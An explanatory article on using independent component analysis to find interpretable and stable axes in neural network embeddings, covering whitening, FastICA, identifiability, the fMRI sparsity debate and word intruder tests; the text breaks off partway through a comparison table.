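# Independent component analysis of learned embeddings: interpretable axes and their stability across trained models

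## What is an embedding space, and what would make its axes meaningful?

An embedding is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a trained neural network assigns to an input such as an image or a token (a word or a piece of one). A list of d numbers places the input at a point in a d-dimensional embedding space, where inputs that the network treats alike tend to lie close together. The numbers result from training, and no engineer decides what each one should stand for. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that describes the same points along new axes, chosen so that the data along them look as little like a bell curve as possible. People can often name what such an axis tracks. A finding about one model carries over to others only to the extent that these axes recur when someone repeats the analysis, retrains the model or turns to a different model.

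### A word, an image and a running vector

Word vectors are the easiest case, because a model such as GloVe has one vector for each word in its vocabulary, whatever sentence the word appears in. Image vectors come from image classifiers such as ResNet-18, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. A final linear layer converts that list into one score per class.

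Transformer language models keep a vector for every token and update it at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to read from it, does its computation, and multiplies the result by another matrix before adding it back. The stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Its value after a chosen layer serves as the embedding of a token in context.

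### Directions, angles and bases

A concept direction is a direction in an embedding space along which a nameable property varies. Gender is the standard example. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the early finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding the same vector moves "king" close to "queen" and "man" close to "woman". Such regularities are inconsistent. GloVe reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Some concepts do not lie along a line. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, the days of the week form a circle.

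Reading a concept off an embedding means taking the inner product of the embedding and a vector that represents the concept. The inner product multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. If one vector has length 1, the inner product measures how far the other extends in its direction. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by both lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and practitioners routinely use it to judge how alike two inputs are.

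A basis is a set of d directions such that every vector in the space can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates in that basis. A model's raw coordinates are the weights in the basis its code uses, and the same vector has different coordinates in a different basis. Asking whether the axes of an embedding space are meaningful therefore means asking whether there is a reason to prefer one basis over others.

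### Why raw coordinates need not mean anything

Let x be an embedding and U the weight matrix of the next layer, which computes Ux. Take any matrix M with an inverse M⁻¹ that undoes its effect, and replace every embedding x with Mx and U with UM⁻¹. The next layer then computes (UM⁻¹)(Mx) = Ux, so the model gives the same output for every input even though the embeddings' coordinates have changed. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain why we shouldn't expect a single coordinate of a word embedding to be more special than any other direction.

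Suppose a toy model with a two-dimensional embedding space stores "king" at (2, 1) and "queen" at (2, −1), so that the first coordinate tracks royalty and the second tracks gender. The next layer has weights (0, 1), so it outputs only the gender coordinate, which is 1 for "king". The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. It sends "king" to (0.4, 2.2), since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. If the next layer's weights change to (−0.8, 0.6) to compensate, its output is still −0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1. The last column of the table shows a different invertible matrix, which triples the second coordinate and leaves the first unchanged.

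| | As stored | After the rotation | After the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "king" | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | (2, 3) |
| "queen" | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, −3) |
| Next layer's weights | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1/3) |
| Output for "king" and "queen" | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Cosine similarity of the two words | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.38 |

After the rotation, neither coordinate tracks gender by itself, and the difference between "king" and "queen" changes from (0, 2) to (−1.6, 1.2). The rotation preserves angles because it preserves inner products. The stretch keeps gender on its own axis but changes the angles, so two words that looked similar now look opposed. In general, applying M changes the inner product of x and y from xᵀy to xᵀMᵀMy. These are equal for all vectors only when M is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of them.

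Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, carried out this operation on trained networks, inserting an invertible matrix after a hidden layer and the matrix's inverse into the classifier that followed. In a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of inputs shifted by 0.13 on average. Each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a mean overlap of 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list). That means about eight in ten stayed on the list, although Cain describes it as roughly 28% of neighbours changing. The cosine similarity of two embeddings therefore depends partly on a choice of coordinates that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

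Language models have the same freedom at their output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of the next token as proportional to the exponential of an inner product between a context vector and a token vector. Multiplying all token vectors by an invertible matrix A and all context vectors by the transpose of A⁻¹ leaves every probability unchanged. The freedom is narrower inside the residual stream. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, points out that the token embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share one rotation, since every layer adds to the same stream. A stretch is not an exact symmetry, because modern transformers divide the stream by its size before each layer, and a stretch changes that size by different factors for different tokens.

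Retraining a network shows how little a coordinate's number means. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trained ResNet-18 three times on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed. Across test images, coordinate j in one copy had an average correlation of 0.003 with coordinate j in another. They then used half of the images to find the rotation or reflection that best maps one copy onto another, and the correlation rose to 0.813 on the other half. The near-zero correlation before alignment is only weak evidence that the coordinates themselves differ, since reordering identical coordinates would also produce it. The correlation after alignment shows that the copies shared most of their content.

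### How a coordinate can become special anyway

The matrix argument assumes that the next operation on the embedding is linear. Many layers instead apply an activation function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the stored "queen", (2, −1), into (2, 0). Rotating "queen" first gives (2, 1), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (2, −1). Because the results differ, no change of weights can compensate for the rotation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis singled out in this way privileged, and they stress that a privileged basis makes it possible, but not certain, that concepts line up with coordinates.

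In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is puzzling because no activation function acts on the residual stream itself. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not need those coordinates to work. They then trained a model whose layers all computed in one basis but passed information to each other through a rotated one. The extreme values appeared only in the basis in which the layers computed. After ruling out the normalization step and rounding error, they suspected Adam, the usual optimizer (the rule that updates a model's weights during training), but did not claim to have proved it.

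Adam gives every weight its own step size, based on a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains that squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Plain gradient descent therefore takes an equivalent course after any rotation of the coordinates, but Adam does so only after reorderings and sign flips. Singh initialized pairs of transformers that computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside their attention heads. Under Adam, the two models in each pair diverged at the first step.

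Later experiments partly support the suspicion. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a model with 12 million parameters developed no privileged basis when trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. At 1.4 billion parameters, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found that changing the optimizer was not enough to prevent extreme activations, or outliers. They also had to remove the separate scaling factors for each coordinate in the normalization layers and add a matrix that spreads out the token embeddings. Together, the changes cut excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a bell curve, from 1818.56 to 0.04. Models with and without the outliers performed about equally well at full precision. A coordinate can therefore have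 unusually large values because of how engineers trained the model, even if it doesn't represent a concept.

### Choosing axes by variance, and two alternatives

An analyst who cannot rely on the stored axes needs a rule for choosing others. The most familiar is principal component analysis (PCA), which starts by subtracting the average embedding. The first axis is the direction in which the points have the greatest variance, or spread. Each later axis is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there is one axis per dimension.

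The directions of greatest variance, which PCA finds, need not correspond to concepts. Variance depends on scale. If royalty has variance 4 in the toy model, gender has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, PCA puts royalty first. The stretch in the table raises the variance of gender to 9, which reverses the order without changing what the model does. When two uncorrelated concepts have equal variance, every direction in their plane has that same variance, so PCA can't distinguish the concepts' directions from the others. PCA's axes are also always perpendicular, even when the concepts' directions are not.

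The largest source of variation may also be unwanted. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) describes how cell images from different microscopes, laboratories or experiments differ in ways unrelated to biology. A direction of high variance may therefore reflect only which microscope took the picture.

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) reports a test of how well similarities between word vectors match reference ratings when only the ten largest of each word's 300 coordinates are kept. The average correlation across six sets of ratings was 0.20 with the raw coordinates, 0.27 with PCA's and 0.39 with ICA's, compared with 0.48 when all 300 were kept. ICA evidently concentrates more of a word's meaning in a few coordinates, but this alone does not mean that any single axis can be named.

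A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to express an embedding as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which can hold many more directions than the embedding has coordinates. In October 2023, Anthropic reported in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that an SAE had extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

### Three questions about stability

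Whichever rule we use to choose the axes, we can ask whether we would get the same axes a second time. This question has three versions, and answering one does not answer the others.

**Refit stability** concerns only the analysis, and means that ICA finds the same axes each time it is fitted to the same saved embeddings. ICA searches from a random starting point, so running the same script twice could produce different axes. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) checked for this by fitting ICA from eight starting points to each combination of model and dataset.

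**Retraining stability** is whether the same axes reappear when a model is retrained with the same code and data but a new random seed. They may not, even if the new model performs just as well. Nelson and colleagues use the term statistical identifiability to mean that retraining yields the same embeddings, up to a simple transformation and a small error. They treat whether the embeddings match real factors in the world as a separate question. The distinction matters in practice because an axis that reflects only which microscope took an image could return in every retraining.

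**Cross-model stability** allows the architecture, training data, language or kind of input to change as well. A company faces this version of the problem when it replaces its English-language model with another supplier's multilingual one. Lee and colleagues warn that evidence for a concept direction in one model guarantees nothing about a model with different data or architecture.

Suppose a researcher has found an axis for formal writing in one model and wants to find it in another. If the axis disappears when ICA is refitted to the first model's embeddings, it may be an accident of the search, and there is little point in looking further. If it recurs across refits but not after retraining, it is specific to one trained model. Even an axis that does recur in another model can't be found there by copying its coordinates. In the toy model, the weights for gender were (0, 1) before the rotation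 and (−0.8, 0.6) after it, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random rotation would typically leave a similarity of about 0.03 in size, no more than between two random directions. Yet both sets of weights give "king" a score of 1 and "queen" a score of −1, so a researcher can recognise the shared concept by feeding the same inputs to both models and comparing the scores.

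## How does ICA choose its axes, and when does the data not fix them?

Engineers developed ICA to separate mixed signals. If two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on where everyone stands. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) introduce ICA with this "cocktail-party problem" in *Independent component analysis*. The task is to recover both voices from the two recordings without knowing the weights. An embedding poses a similar problem if each of its coordinates is a weighted sum of several properties of the input.

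Jutten and Herault (1988), in *Une solution neuromimétique au problème de séparation de sources*, started from the signals that a moving joint sends along two kinds of nerve fibre, each of which carries a blend of the joint's speed and position. Because people still perceive speed and position separately, Jutten and Herault supposed that the nervous system can unmix such signals, and they built a small artificial network to do the same. Their first learning rule settled once the network's outputs were uncorrelated, but this did not separate the sources. The rule worked only after they added nonlinear functions of the outputs. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, later defined ICA in general terms as the search for a linear transformation that minimizes the statistical dependence between the resulting coordinates.

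### The model

ICA assumes that x = As, where x is an embedding minus the average embedding, s is a list of unknown source values, and A is an unknown, invertible mixing matrix. For word vectors, one source might track whether a word concerns food and another whether it is plural. Each column of A is the direction in which the embedding moves when the corresponding source increases by one. The equation is a hypothesis about the shape of the data, since training does not literally mix sources to produce embeddings.

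The sources must be statistically independent, meaning that the value of one doesn't help predict the others. This is stronger than being uncorrelated. In an example from Hyvärinen and Oja, a point takes the positions (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. Its coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves the points to the corners of a square, where each coordinate is either 0.71 or −0.71 and neither helps predict the other. The correlation is zero both before and after the rotation, so correlations alone can't identify the independent axes.

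### Centring and whitening

After subtracting the average embedding, ICA whitens the data with a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each one variance 1. The covariance matrix of the embeddings is C = VΛVᵀ, where the columns of V are PCA's axes and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances along them. The whitening matrix K = Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀ expresses an embedding in PCA's coordinates and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Analysts often drop the axes of smallest variance at this point, which can reduce noise and overfitting, according to Hyvärinen and Oja.

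If the model holds, the whitened data are z = Kx = (KA)s. Both z and s have uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, so KA must be a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two. In 300 dimensions, this reduces the unknowns from the 90,000 entries of the mixing matrix to 44,850 rotation angles. Hyvärinen and Oja remark that whitening in this sense solves half of the problem.

Whitening also undoes the stretch that changed the angle between "king" and "queen" in the toy model. If we replace every x with Mx, for any invertible M, the whitened data change only by a rotation or reflection. ICA then searches over all rotations, so it can find the same component scores as before, provided the analyst has dropped no axes. PCA lacks this property, and in the toy model the stretch reversed the order of its axes.

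### Measuring distance from a bell curve

After whitening, ICA only has to find the right rotation. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends towards a Gaussian distribution, so a mixture of sources is usually closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves. The directions along which the whitened data look least Gaussian are therefore good candidates for the sources.

The simplest measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which for a coordinate y with mean 0 and variance 1 is kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3, where E is the average over the data. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for distributions with a sharp peak and long tails (3 for the Laplace distribution) and negative for flat ones (−1.2 for a uniform distribution). ICA maximizes its absolute value or square, because both positive and negative values indicate a departure from a Gaussian.

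Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because it averages fourth powers. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, one input 10 standard deviations from the mean adds 10⁴/10,000 = 1 to the estimate, which is enough to make an otherwise Gaussian coordinate look like a promising axis.

Negentropy has a better theoretical basis. It is J(y) = H(y_gauss) − H(y), where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and y_gauss is a Gaussian with the same variance as y. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so J is zero for a Gaussian and positive for anything else. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, for uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1,

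I(y₁, …, y_d) = constant − [J(y₁) + … + J(y_d)],

where the mutual information I is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. Making the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible in total therefore makes them as independent as possible, which is Comon's definition of ICA. The equation holds even if the data contain no truly independent sources, although the lowest mutual information is then above zero.

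Computing negentropy exactly requires the whole distribution of y, which is hard to estimate. Hyvärinen and Oja instead use the approximation J(y) ∝ (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])², where ν is a standard Gaussian variable and the analyst chooses the function G. A common choice is G(u) = log cosh u, which grows roughly in proportion to |u| when |u| is large. The input that added 1 to the kurtosis estimate adds less than 0.001 to the average of log cosh.

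### The FastICA update

FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, finds a direction by repeating a short calculation. Let w be a unit vector in the whitened space, so that wᵀz is an input's score along w. Let g be the derivative of G, and g′ the derivative of g. For the log-cosh contrast, g is tanh.

1. Start with a random w.
2. Compute w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w.
3. Divide w⁺ by its length to get the new w.
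4. Return to step 2 until w stops turning, apart from a possible change of sign.

Step 2 approximates Newton's method. At the best direction, E[z g(wᵀz)] is parallel to w, and Newton's method would find a w that meets this condition by inverting a matrix of derivatives. FastICA approximates that matrix by a multiple of the identity, which is trivial to invert. There is also no step size to tune.

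The calculation is easiest to follow when kurtosis is the measure, so g(u) = u³. Suppose two independent sources have the same excess kurtosis k, and w lies at an angle t from the first, with coordinates (cos t, sin t). Step 2 turns these into (k cos³t, k sin³t). After step 3, the tangent of the new angle is the cube of the tangent of the old one. A search that starts at 30 degrees moves to 10.9 degrees, then to 0.4, and then to within a ten-thousandth of a degree of the first source. If k is zero, step 2 gives a vector of length zero, which has no direction.

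To find several components, FastICA must stop its vectors from converging on the same source. It can find the vectors one at a time, removing from each new vector any part that lies along the earlier ones. It can also update all the vectors together and make them perpendicular after every round.

### Reading and writing a component

FastICA finds directions that form the rows of a rotation matrix W. Multiplying W by the whitening matrix K gives the reading map R = WK, so a centred embedding x has the component scores s = Rx. Each row of R is a reading direction, whose inner product with x is one component's score. The writing map D is the inverse of R, or its pseudoinverse if the analyst dropped some axes. Each column of D is a writing direction, which raises one component's score by one when added to an embedding and leaves the other scores unchanged. If the model holds and the sources have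 variance 1, D equals the mixing matrix A up to the order and signs of its columns.

A component's reading and writing directions can differ a great deal. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate the model with a mixing matrix whose rows are (2, 3) and (2, 1). Its columns, (2, 2) and (3, 1), are the writing directions. The rows of its inverse, (−0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, −0.5), are the reading directions. The first component's two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.45, because its reading direction must be perpendicular to the second component's writing direction. PCA finds neither source. Its first axis lies at 30 degrees to the horizontal, between the writing directions at 45 and 18 degrees, so it blends the two sources.

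In general D = CRᵀ, so multiplying a reading direction (a row of R) by the covariance matrix C gives the matching writing direction (a column of D). The two point the same way only when the reading direction lies along a PCA axis. The reading direction is for measuring a concept, and the writing direction is for adding it to an embedding.

### What the data can determine

Comon proved the central theorem on identifiability, which is whether the search has a unique answer. If the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the mixing matrix is invertible, then the distribution of x determines the sources up to their order, sign and scale.

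More data does not help ICA determine the scale, sign or order of the sources. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both or reordering the sources and their columns together. ICA fixes the scale by giving every source variance 1, which leaves the components determined up to a signed permutation, meaning a reordering with some signs flipped. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, restate the theorem with reordering as the only remaining freedom, but fixing the variance does not fix the sign. For example, a component on which food words score high is equivalent to one with every score negated, on which they score low.

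*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* (2004) gives a simpler proof than Comon's. It uses the fact that coordinates with a smooth joint density are independent exactly when the matrix of second derivatives of their log-density is diagonal everywhere. If h₁(s₁) and h₂(s₂) are the second derivatives of two sources' log-densities, rotating the axes by an angle t makes the off-diagonal entry of the matrix (h₁(s₁) − h₂(s₂)) sin t cos t. For the rotated coordinates to be independent too, this entry must be zero at every point. So either t is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only reorders the axes and flips signs, or h₁(s₁) equals h₂(s₂) for all values of s₁ and s₂. In the second case, h₁ and h₂ are the same constant, so both sources are Gaussian, because only a Gaussian has a log-density with a constant second derivative.

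Two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 have a joint density proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round, so rotating it doesn't change its distribution, and the data cannot fix the axes. If a larger dataset has several Gaussian sources among many others, ICA can still find the non-Gaussian ones, and only the axes within the Gaussian part are arbitrary. If a model were trained to have fully Gaussian embeddings, all of its ICA axes would be arbitrary. Ordinary word vectors are not fully Gaussian. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, the axes ICA found in whitened word vectors were far less Gaussian than PCA's.

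### A plain axis and a faint one

The theorem concerns the exact distribution, but an analyst only has a sample. How well the sample fixes an axis depends on how far the sources are from Gaussian.

The two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, again have variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis k. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by a multiplies its kurtosis by a⁴. A direction at angle t from the first source gives the score cos t · s₁ + sin t · s₂, which therefore has kurtosis k(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

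| Angle from the first source | Kurtosis if k = 3 | Kurtosis if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 0.1 |
| 15° | 2.63 | 0.088 |
| 30° | 1.88 | 0.063 |
| 45° | 1.5 | 0.05 |

For nearly Gaussian data, the standard error of a kurtosis estimate from n inputs is about √(24/n), or 0.049 for 10,000 inputs. When k = 0.1, kurtosis drops by only 0.05 from the best direction to the worst, so sampling error could put the peak in almost any direction. Reducing the error to a tenth of the drop would take nearly a million inputs. When k = 3, as for Laplace sources, long tails raise the standard error to about 0.34, but the drop is 1.5, so the axis is still easy to identify.

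The same embedding space can have some axes that the data fixes and others that it doesn't. ICA returns as many components as the analyst asks for, even from a sample of pure Gaussian noise, because random fluctuations make some directions look slightly less Gaussian than others. The analyst therefore can't tell from a list of components which ones the data fixed.

High dimensions make the search harder. An equal blend of m sources, each with kurtosis k, has kurtosis k/m. In 300 dimensions, with k = 3 for every source, a randomly chosen direction typically has a kurtosis of about 0.03, so almost every direction looks Gaussian even though 300 directions are strongly non-Gaussian.

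### When the model is wrong

Properties of real inputs rarely vary independently. A word about food, for example, is more likely than most to be a noun. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that when ICA's independence assumption fails, the algorithm still returns the least Gaussian directions, which statisticians have long sought through projection pursuit. These directions can reveal structure that PCA's first axis hides. In one of Hyvärinen and Oja's illustrations, the data form two clusters, and the direction of greatest variance runs parallel to the gap between them, so the clusters overlap along PCA's first axis. The least Gaussian direction runs across the gap and separates the clusters.

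Dependence can also leave ICA without a best direction. In some language models, for example, the days of the week form a circle. Seven points spaced evenly around a circle are far from Gaussian, but their excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, so it can't be used to choose one pair of axes over another.

If a model has more concepts than dimensions, ICA cannot give each concept its own component. It returns at most d components from a d-dimensional space, so some components must blend several concepts or some concepts must be left out. Squires and Ravikumar describe how sparsity can replace independence as the assumption that identifies the sources. If at most s sources are nonzero for any input, and any 2s columns of the mixing matrix are linearly independent, then under mild further conditions the data determine the sources up to order and scale, even if there are many more sources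 than dimensions. The condition on the columns limits s to at most half the number of dimensions. Squires and Ravikumar note that the usual model behind sparse autoencoders does not impose this condition, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to them.

Outliers are a particular concern with transformers. The extreme coordinates of the residual stream have very high kurtosis, so ICA may return one of them as a component whether or not it represents a concept. The log-cosh contrast reduces the influence of a few extreme inputs, but it still favours long-tailed distributions.

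The search can also stop at a peak of non-Gaussianity that doesn't correspond to any source. If the ICA model holds exactly, Hyvärinen and Oja count two peaks for each source, one for each sign, and the task is to find them all. A finite sample or dependent sources can create further peaks, and which one FastICA reaches may depend on its random start. On some language models, FastICA doesn't converge within the allowed number of steps.

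### How ICA differs from varimax

Factor analysis, a family of methods from psychology and statistics, explains the correlations among many measured variables by a few hidden factors. Rotating the factors does not change the correlations they explain, so the analyst needs another rule to choose a rotation. One popular rule, varimax, uses the loadings, which are the weights that connect each variable to each factor. It rotates the factors to maximize the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, so each factor tends to have a few large loadings and many near zero.

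Varimax applied to an embedding in this way would look for factors that involve few of the model's raw coordinates, which is a strange goal if those coordinates are arbitrary. ICA instead chooses axes by how their scores are distributed across inputs, and this distribution does not depend on the raw coordinates.

The two methods become much more similar if an analyst applies varimax to the whitened scores instead of the loadings. Every column of scores has a mean square of 1, so the variance of its squared entries is E[y⁴] − 1. Varimax maximizes the sum of these variances, which is equivalent to maximizing total kurtosis. For sources with long tails, this is a form of ICA, but for flat sources it picks the wrong axes. Two uniform sources each have a kurtosis of −1.2 along their own axes and −0.6 at 45 degrees, so varimax picks the 45-degree mixtures. FastICA picks the sources because it maximizes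 the absolute value of kurtosis.

Hyvärinen, in *Publications by topic*, calls ICA a variant of factor analysis that is "completely identifiable unlike classical methods". De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000), in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, explain that requiring independence rather than only zero correlation removes the rotational freedom of PCA. This advantage depends on the assumption that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian. If that assumption is false, ICA's rotation is also one of several possible conventions.

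### Independence or sparsity?

Brain researchers have argued over whether ICA's success depends on independence. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans record activity at many small locations in the brain, and researchers use ICA to split these recordings into maps of areas that are active together. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that the two most popular algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax, work because the maps are sparse, with only a few active locations each.

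They tested this on artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a rectangular active region whose values were higher on average than the background. The algorithms had to separate two such images from two mixtures of them. Whether the images were independent depended on how much the rectangles overlapped. When the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the area and overlapped just enough to make the images independent, both algorithms failed in one version of the test. Both succeeded when the rectangles did not overlap at all, which made the images dependent. With rectangles covering only 4% and 5% of the area, both algorithms worked at every degree of overlap.

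Daubechies and colleagues then scanned the brains of three volunteers as they watched flashing checkerboard wedges with different overlaps. Whether the two activity patterns were independent made little difference to how well the algorithms recovered them. Recovery was generally better when the analysis covered more of the brain, so that the active regions were a smaller share of the area analyzed.

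Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that the algorithms failed for a simpler reason, because their settings did not suit the source distributions. The distribution of an image combines active and background pixels, and at the sizes where the algorithms failed, it had two peaks and a kurtosis close to zero. FastICA was set to use kurtosis, so it had almost no information for separating the sources, and InfoMax was set for long-tailed sources. Calhoun and colleagues generated independent sources with the same distributions and added a very large active region, chosen to maximize kurtosis. They also tried ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm that can handle both flat and long-tailed sources. The errors in the table run from 0 to 1, and they regard values below 0.1 as good.

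| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA error | InfoMax error | ICA-EBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

FastICA and InfoMax did best on the very large regions, which were the least sparse of the four by Daubechies and colleagues' definition. The two algorithms' errors follow kurtosis much more closely than the size of the active region. Calhoun and colleagues also found a mistake in another of the original arguments, that ICA had separated sparse sources with Gaussian distributions. Those sources were mixtures of Gaussians with different variances, and their excess kurtosis was above 3.

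The reply convincingly explains why the algorithms failed, but it does not settle the whole dispute. Its new box experiments used only independent sources, so they do not explain why dependent sources were so easy to separate when the active regions were small. Calhoun and colleagues answer that ICA researchers already knew the method could tolerate some dependence. The very large regions are also a less clear counterexample than they seem. When a map is active almost everywhere, its few background pixels are far from the average, so after centring they have the same role as the active pixels in a sparse map. Calhoun and colleagues themselves observe that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

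For embeddings, the practical difference between the two positions is small. A component with high positive kurtosis usually has scores near zero for most inputs and large scores for a few, which is what most people mean by sparse. FastICA makes its components uncorrelated and as non-Gaussian as it can, but neither property guarantees independence. An analyst who wants to claim independence has to check the scores, for example by testing whether the squares of two components' scores are correlated. In the four-point example, the coordinates were uncorrelated, but their squares had a correlation of −1.

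## Do the axes ICA finds mean anything to people?

ICA returns components even from random noise, so finding a component is not evidence that it corresponds to a concept. To check, researchers usually collect the inputs that score highest on the component and see whether people can name what those inputs have in common. They did this first with words and later with language models.

### Spotting the odd word out

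Väyrynen and Honkela (2005) compared ICA with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, on tables that count how often each word occurs in various contexts. They concluded that ICA's features fit human intuition better, according to *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022). *WordICA* (Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen, 2010) later applied ICA to the same kind of table.

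Musil and Mareček used word2vec, which trains a small network to produce word vectors. They trained 512-dimensional vectors on a corpus of mostly news and parliamentary proceedings, fitted 512 components, and used the word intruder test to measure how easily people could interpret the components. In this test, an annotator sees five words. Four have the most extreme scores on one side of a component, and the fifth, the intruder, scores high on a different component. If the other four share a meaning, the intruder should stand out. Random guessing identifies the intruder 20% of the time.

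Three people took the test for both sides of every component. On average, they found the intruder in 42% of the ICA lists and 31% of the lists from the raw coordinates. All three picked the right word in 190 of the 1,024 ICA lists, compared with 90 for the raw coordinates. Musil and Mareček also gave the test to GPT-3.5, which found about 467 intruders with ICA, 292 with the raw coordinates and 274 with PCA.

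The 42% success rate understates how many components are meaningful, because most seem to have a meaning on only one side. Musil and Mareček assigned every word to the component on which it had its largest score, positive or negative. In about 70% of the components, more than seven in ten of the assigned words fell on the same side. The remaining components had few words, scattered over both sides, and probably contain noise. If people always find the intruder in a readable list and otherwise guess, a 42% success rate implies that about 27% of the lists were readable. If each readable component has only one readable side, slightly more than half of the components are readable. The same calculation gives about a quarter for the raw coordinates.

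Multiplying two components' scores can also pick out words related to both. In vectors trained on fiction, one component had high scores for words about sound and another for words about animals. The words with the highest product of the two scores included "growl", "barking" and "purr". Multiplying the sound component by one for doors gave "click", "clang" and "creak". Musil and Mareček chose many of these examples by hand, so we can't infer from them how often such combinations work. Other components reflect peculiarities of the training text, such as one from the news corpus that groups the surnames of famous people called David.

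### Ferrari = [cars] + [italian]

The best-known example comes from *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, which also compares axes across languages and models. Its word vectors have 300 dimensions and come from a network trained on 17 million words of English. Each axis takes its name from its highest-scoring word, so [cars] is the axis on which "cars" scores highest. The word "ferrari" has large scores on [cars] and [italian], "kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese], and "sushi" on [dishes] and [japanese]. No word has large scores on both [dishes] and [cars].

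The equals sign is a simplification, since "ferrari" also has smaller scores on the other 298 axes. For each pair of axes in the illustration, the researchers chose words with especially large combined scores rather than at random, so the example only illustrates what a composition of axes would look like. They rely on two larger tests to show that it is typical.

One measure runs the intruder test without human judges. For each axis, it takes the five top words and an intruder that ranks in the lower half on that axis but in the top tenth on another. It divides the average distance from the intruder to the five words by the average distance among the five. The score is the average of this ratio over all axes. A score of 1 means that, on average, the intruder is no farther from the top words than they are from each other.

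The other test sets all but the k largest scores of each word to zero and checks how well the vectors still solve analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", it calculates king − man + woman and looks for "queen" among the ten nearest words. The table compares the results for four ways of choosing axes after whitening. ZCA whitens the data while moving the points as little as possible, so its axes stay close to the raw coordinates.

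| Axes | Intrusion score | Analogies solved, k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0% | 10% | 48% | 54% |
| PCA | 1.13 | 2% | 13% | 48% | 54% |
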